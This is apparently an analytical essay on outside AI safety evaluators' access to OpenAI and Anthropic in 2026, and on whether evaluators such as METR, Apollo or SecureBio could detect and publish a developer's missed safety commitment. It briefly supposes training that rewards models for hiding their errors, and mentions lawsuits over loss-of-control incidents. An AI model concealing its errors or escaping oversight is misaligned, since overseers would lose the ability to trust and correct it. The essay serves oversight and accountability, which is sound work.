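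The three dismissed researchers also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening, given Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. The researchers may resent their former employer, but they saw the negotiations from the inside. Mother Jones is similarly critical and discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI.

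In thezvi's view, the most important gap is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face break-in as an example, but OpenAI left this out.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI did not repeat Altman's promise in its announcement. It presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which did not define access.

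OpenAI is right that standards are lacking. Anthropic said the same in September, and the AI Evaluator Forum has only an early set of terms, AEF-1, which a few evaluators have adopted. The worry about leaks is also serious. CNA reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and METR, one of OpenAI's chosen evaluators, also works inside Anthropic.

Neither point fully explains the terms. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards a month earlier and still let METR talk to its staff freely. It has just as much to lose from a leak, and it handled that risk by excluding model architecture and keeping a right to redact. OpenAI could do the same, or require METR to use separate teams for the two companies. Fear of leaks is also a better reason to restrict what evaluators take away than to choose whom they meet.

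A better defence of a narrow start is that evaluators are also learning. A team that can't keep up with a single incident, even with help from AI agents, might not make good use of the whole company's records. Apollo may get further in four months with four clear questions than with a general invitation to look around. This argument is good for this winter, but it will be weaker in 2027 if the same restrictions are still in place.

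EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. This may refer to the November terms rather than a new restriction. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Neither METR's team at Anthropic nor OpenAI's four assessors seem to have published results under the new arrangements by then, so Anthropic's more generous terms are also largely untested. Their first real test will come when evaluators reach a finding that Anthropic would prefer to keep quiet and that falls near the edge of one of its redaction categories.

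### Who would hear about an unmet condition

Suppose a developer has released a model under the condition in the invented example, which gives the developer ninety days to retrain the model while a filter blocks dangerous requests. On day 91 the retraining isn't finished, and the filter has been off for a week on one of the platforms where the model runs.

If the developer were Anthropic, METR's team could probably find this out by looking at internal records and asking the engineers, who would be free to answer. The team could then publish that the deadline had passed and the filter had failed. Anthropic might require METR to leave out details that would help an attacker, and METR could say whether it thought that was justified. But METR's six people can't watch everything, and this subject may not be one of their priorities.

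SecureBio, which has the outside specialists in this subject, has much less freedom. It reviews one chapter of a published report rather than the day-to-day running of the filters, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In this same area, Anthropic discovered that it had overlooked its contractors' platforms. If SecureBio found a similar gap, Anthropic could stop SecureBio from publishing it. Moving SecureBio up to the second tier would remove that veto without giving it an employee's access.

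At OpenAI, the missed deadline would be outside the scope of all four organisations' work, because none of them is assigned to check safeguards against users who ask for dangerous help. METR's second study might come close if METR and OpenAI agree to include filters for such requests. If an approved employee told an Apollo researcher about the lapse, the researcher could publish it only with OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof. That proof would probably be in records unrelated to Apollo's four questions.

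A condition within Apollo's area of study would be easier to check. If OpenAI had promised to stop its training from rewarding models that hide their errors, Apollo could examine the rewards and test the checkpoints from before and after the change. It could then report that the fix had not worked, or that OpenAI had withheld what Apollo needed to find out. Goodfire might notice the same fault by examining the model's internals and tell OpenAI's researchers, who could start correcting it that day, but people outside the company might not know that it had missed a commitment.

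Transluce might find that the tests meant to show that the condition had been met were too easy. If OpenAI used the model only internally, Transluce could tell OpenAI but not the public.

In all of these cases, the developer could keep the model running. The evaluator can only inform those with other powers, such as customers, directors or a state government. ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over what he described as 80 incidents involving a loss of control. A published finding that a developer had missed its own deadline could give an official like him a reason to investigate, but if only the developer had read the finding, he would need to know enough already to ask for it.
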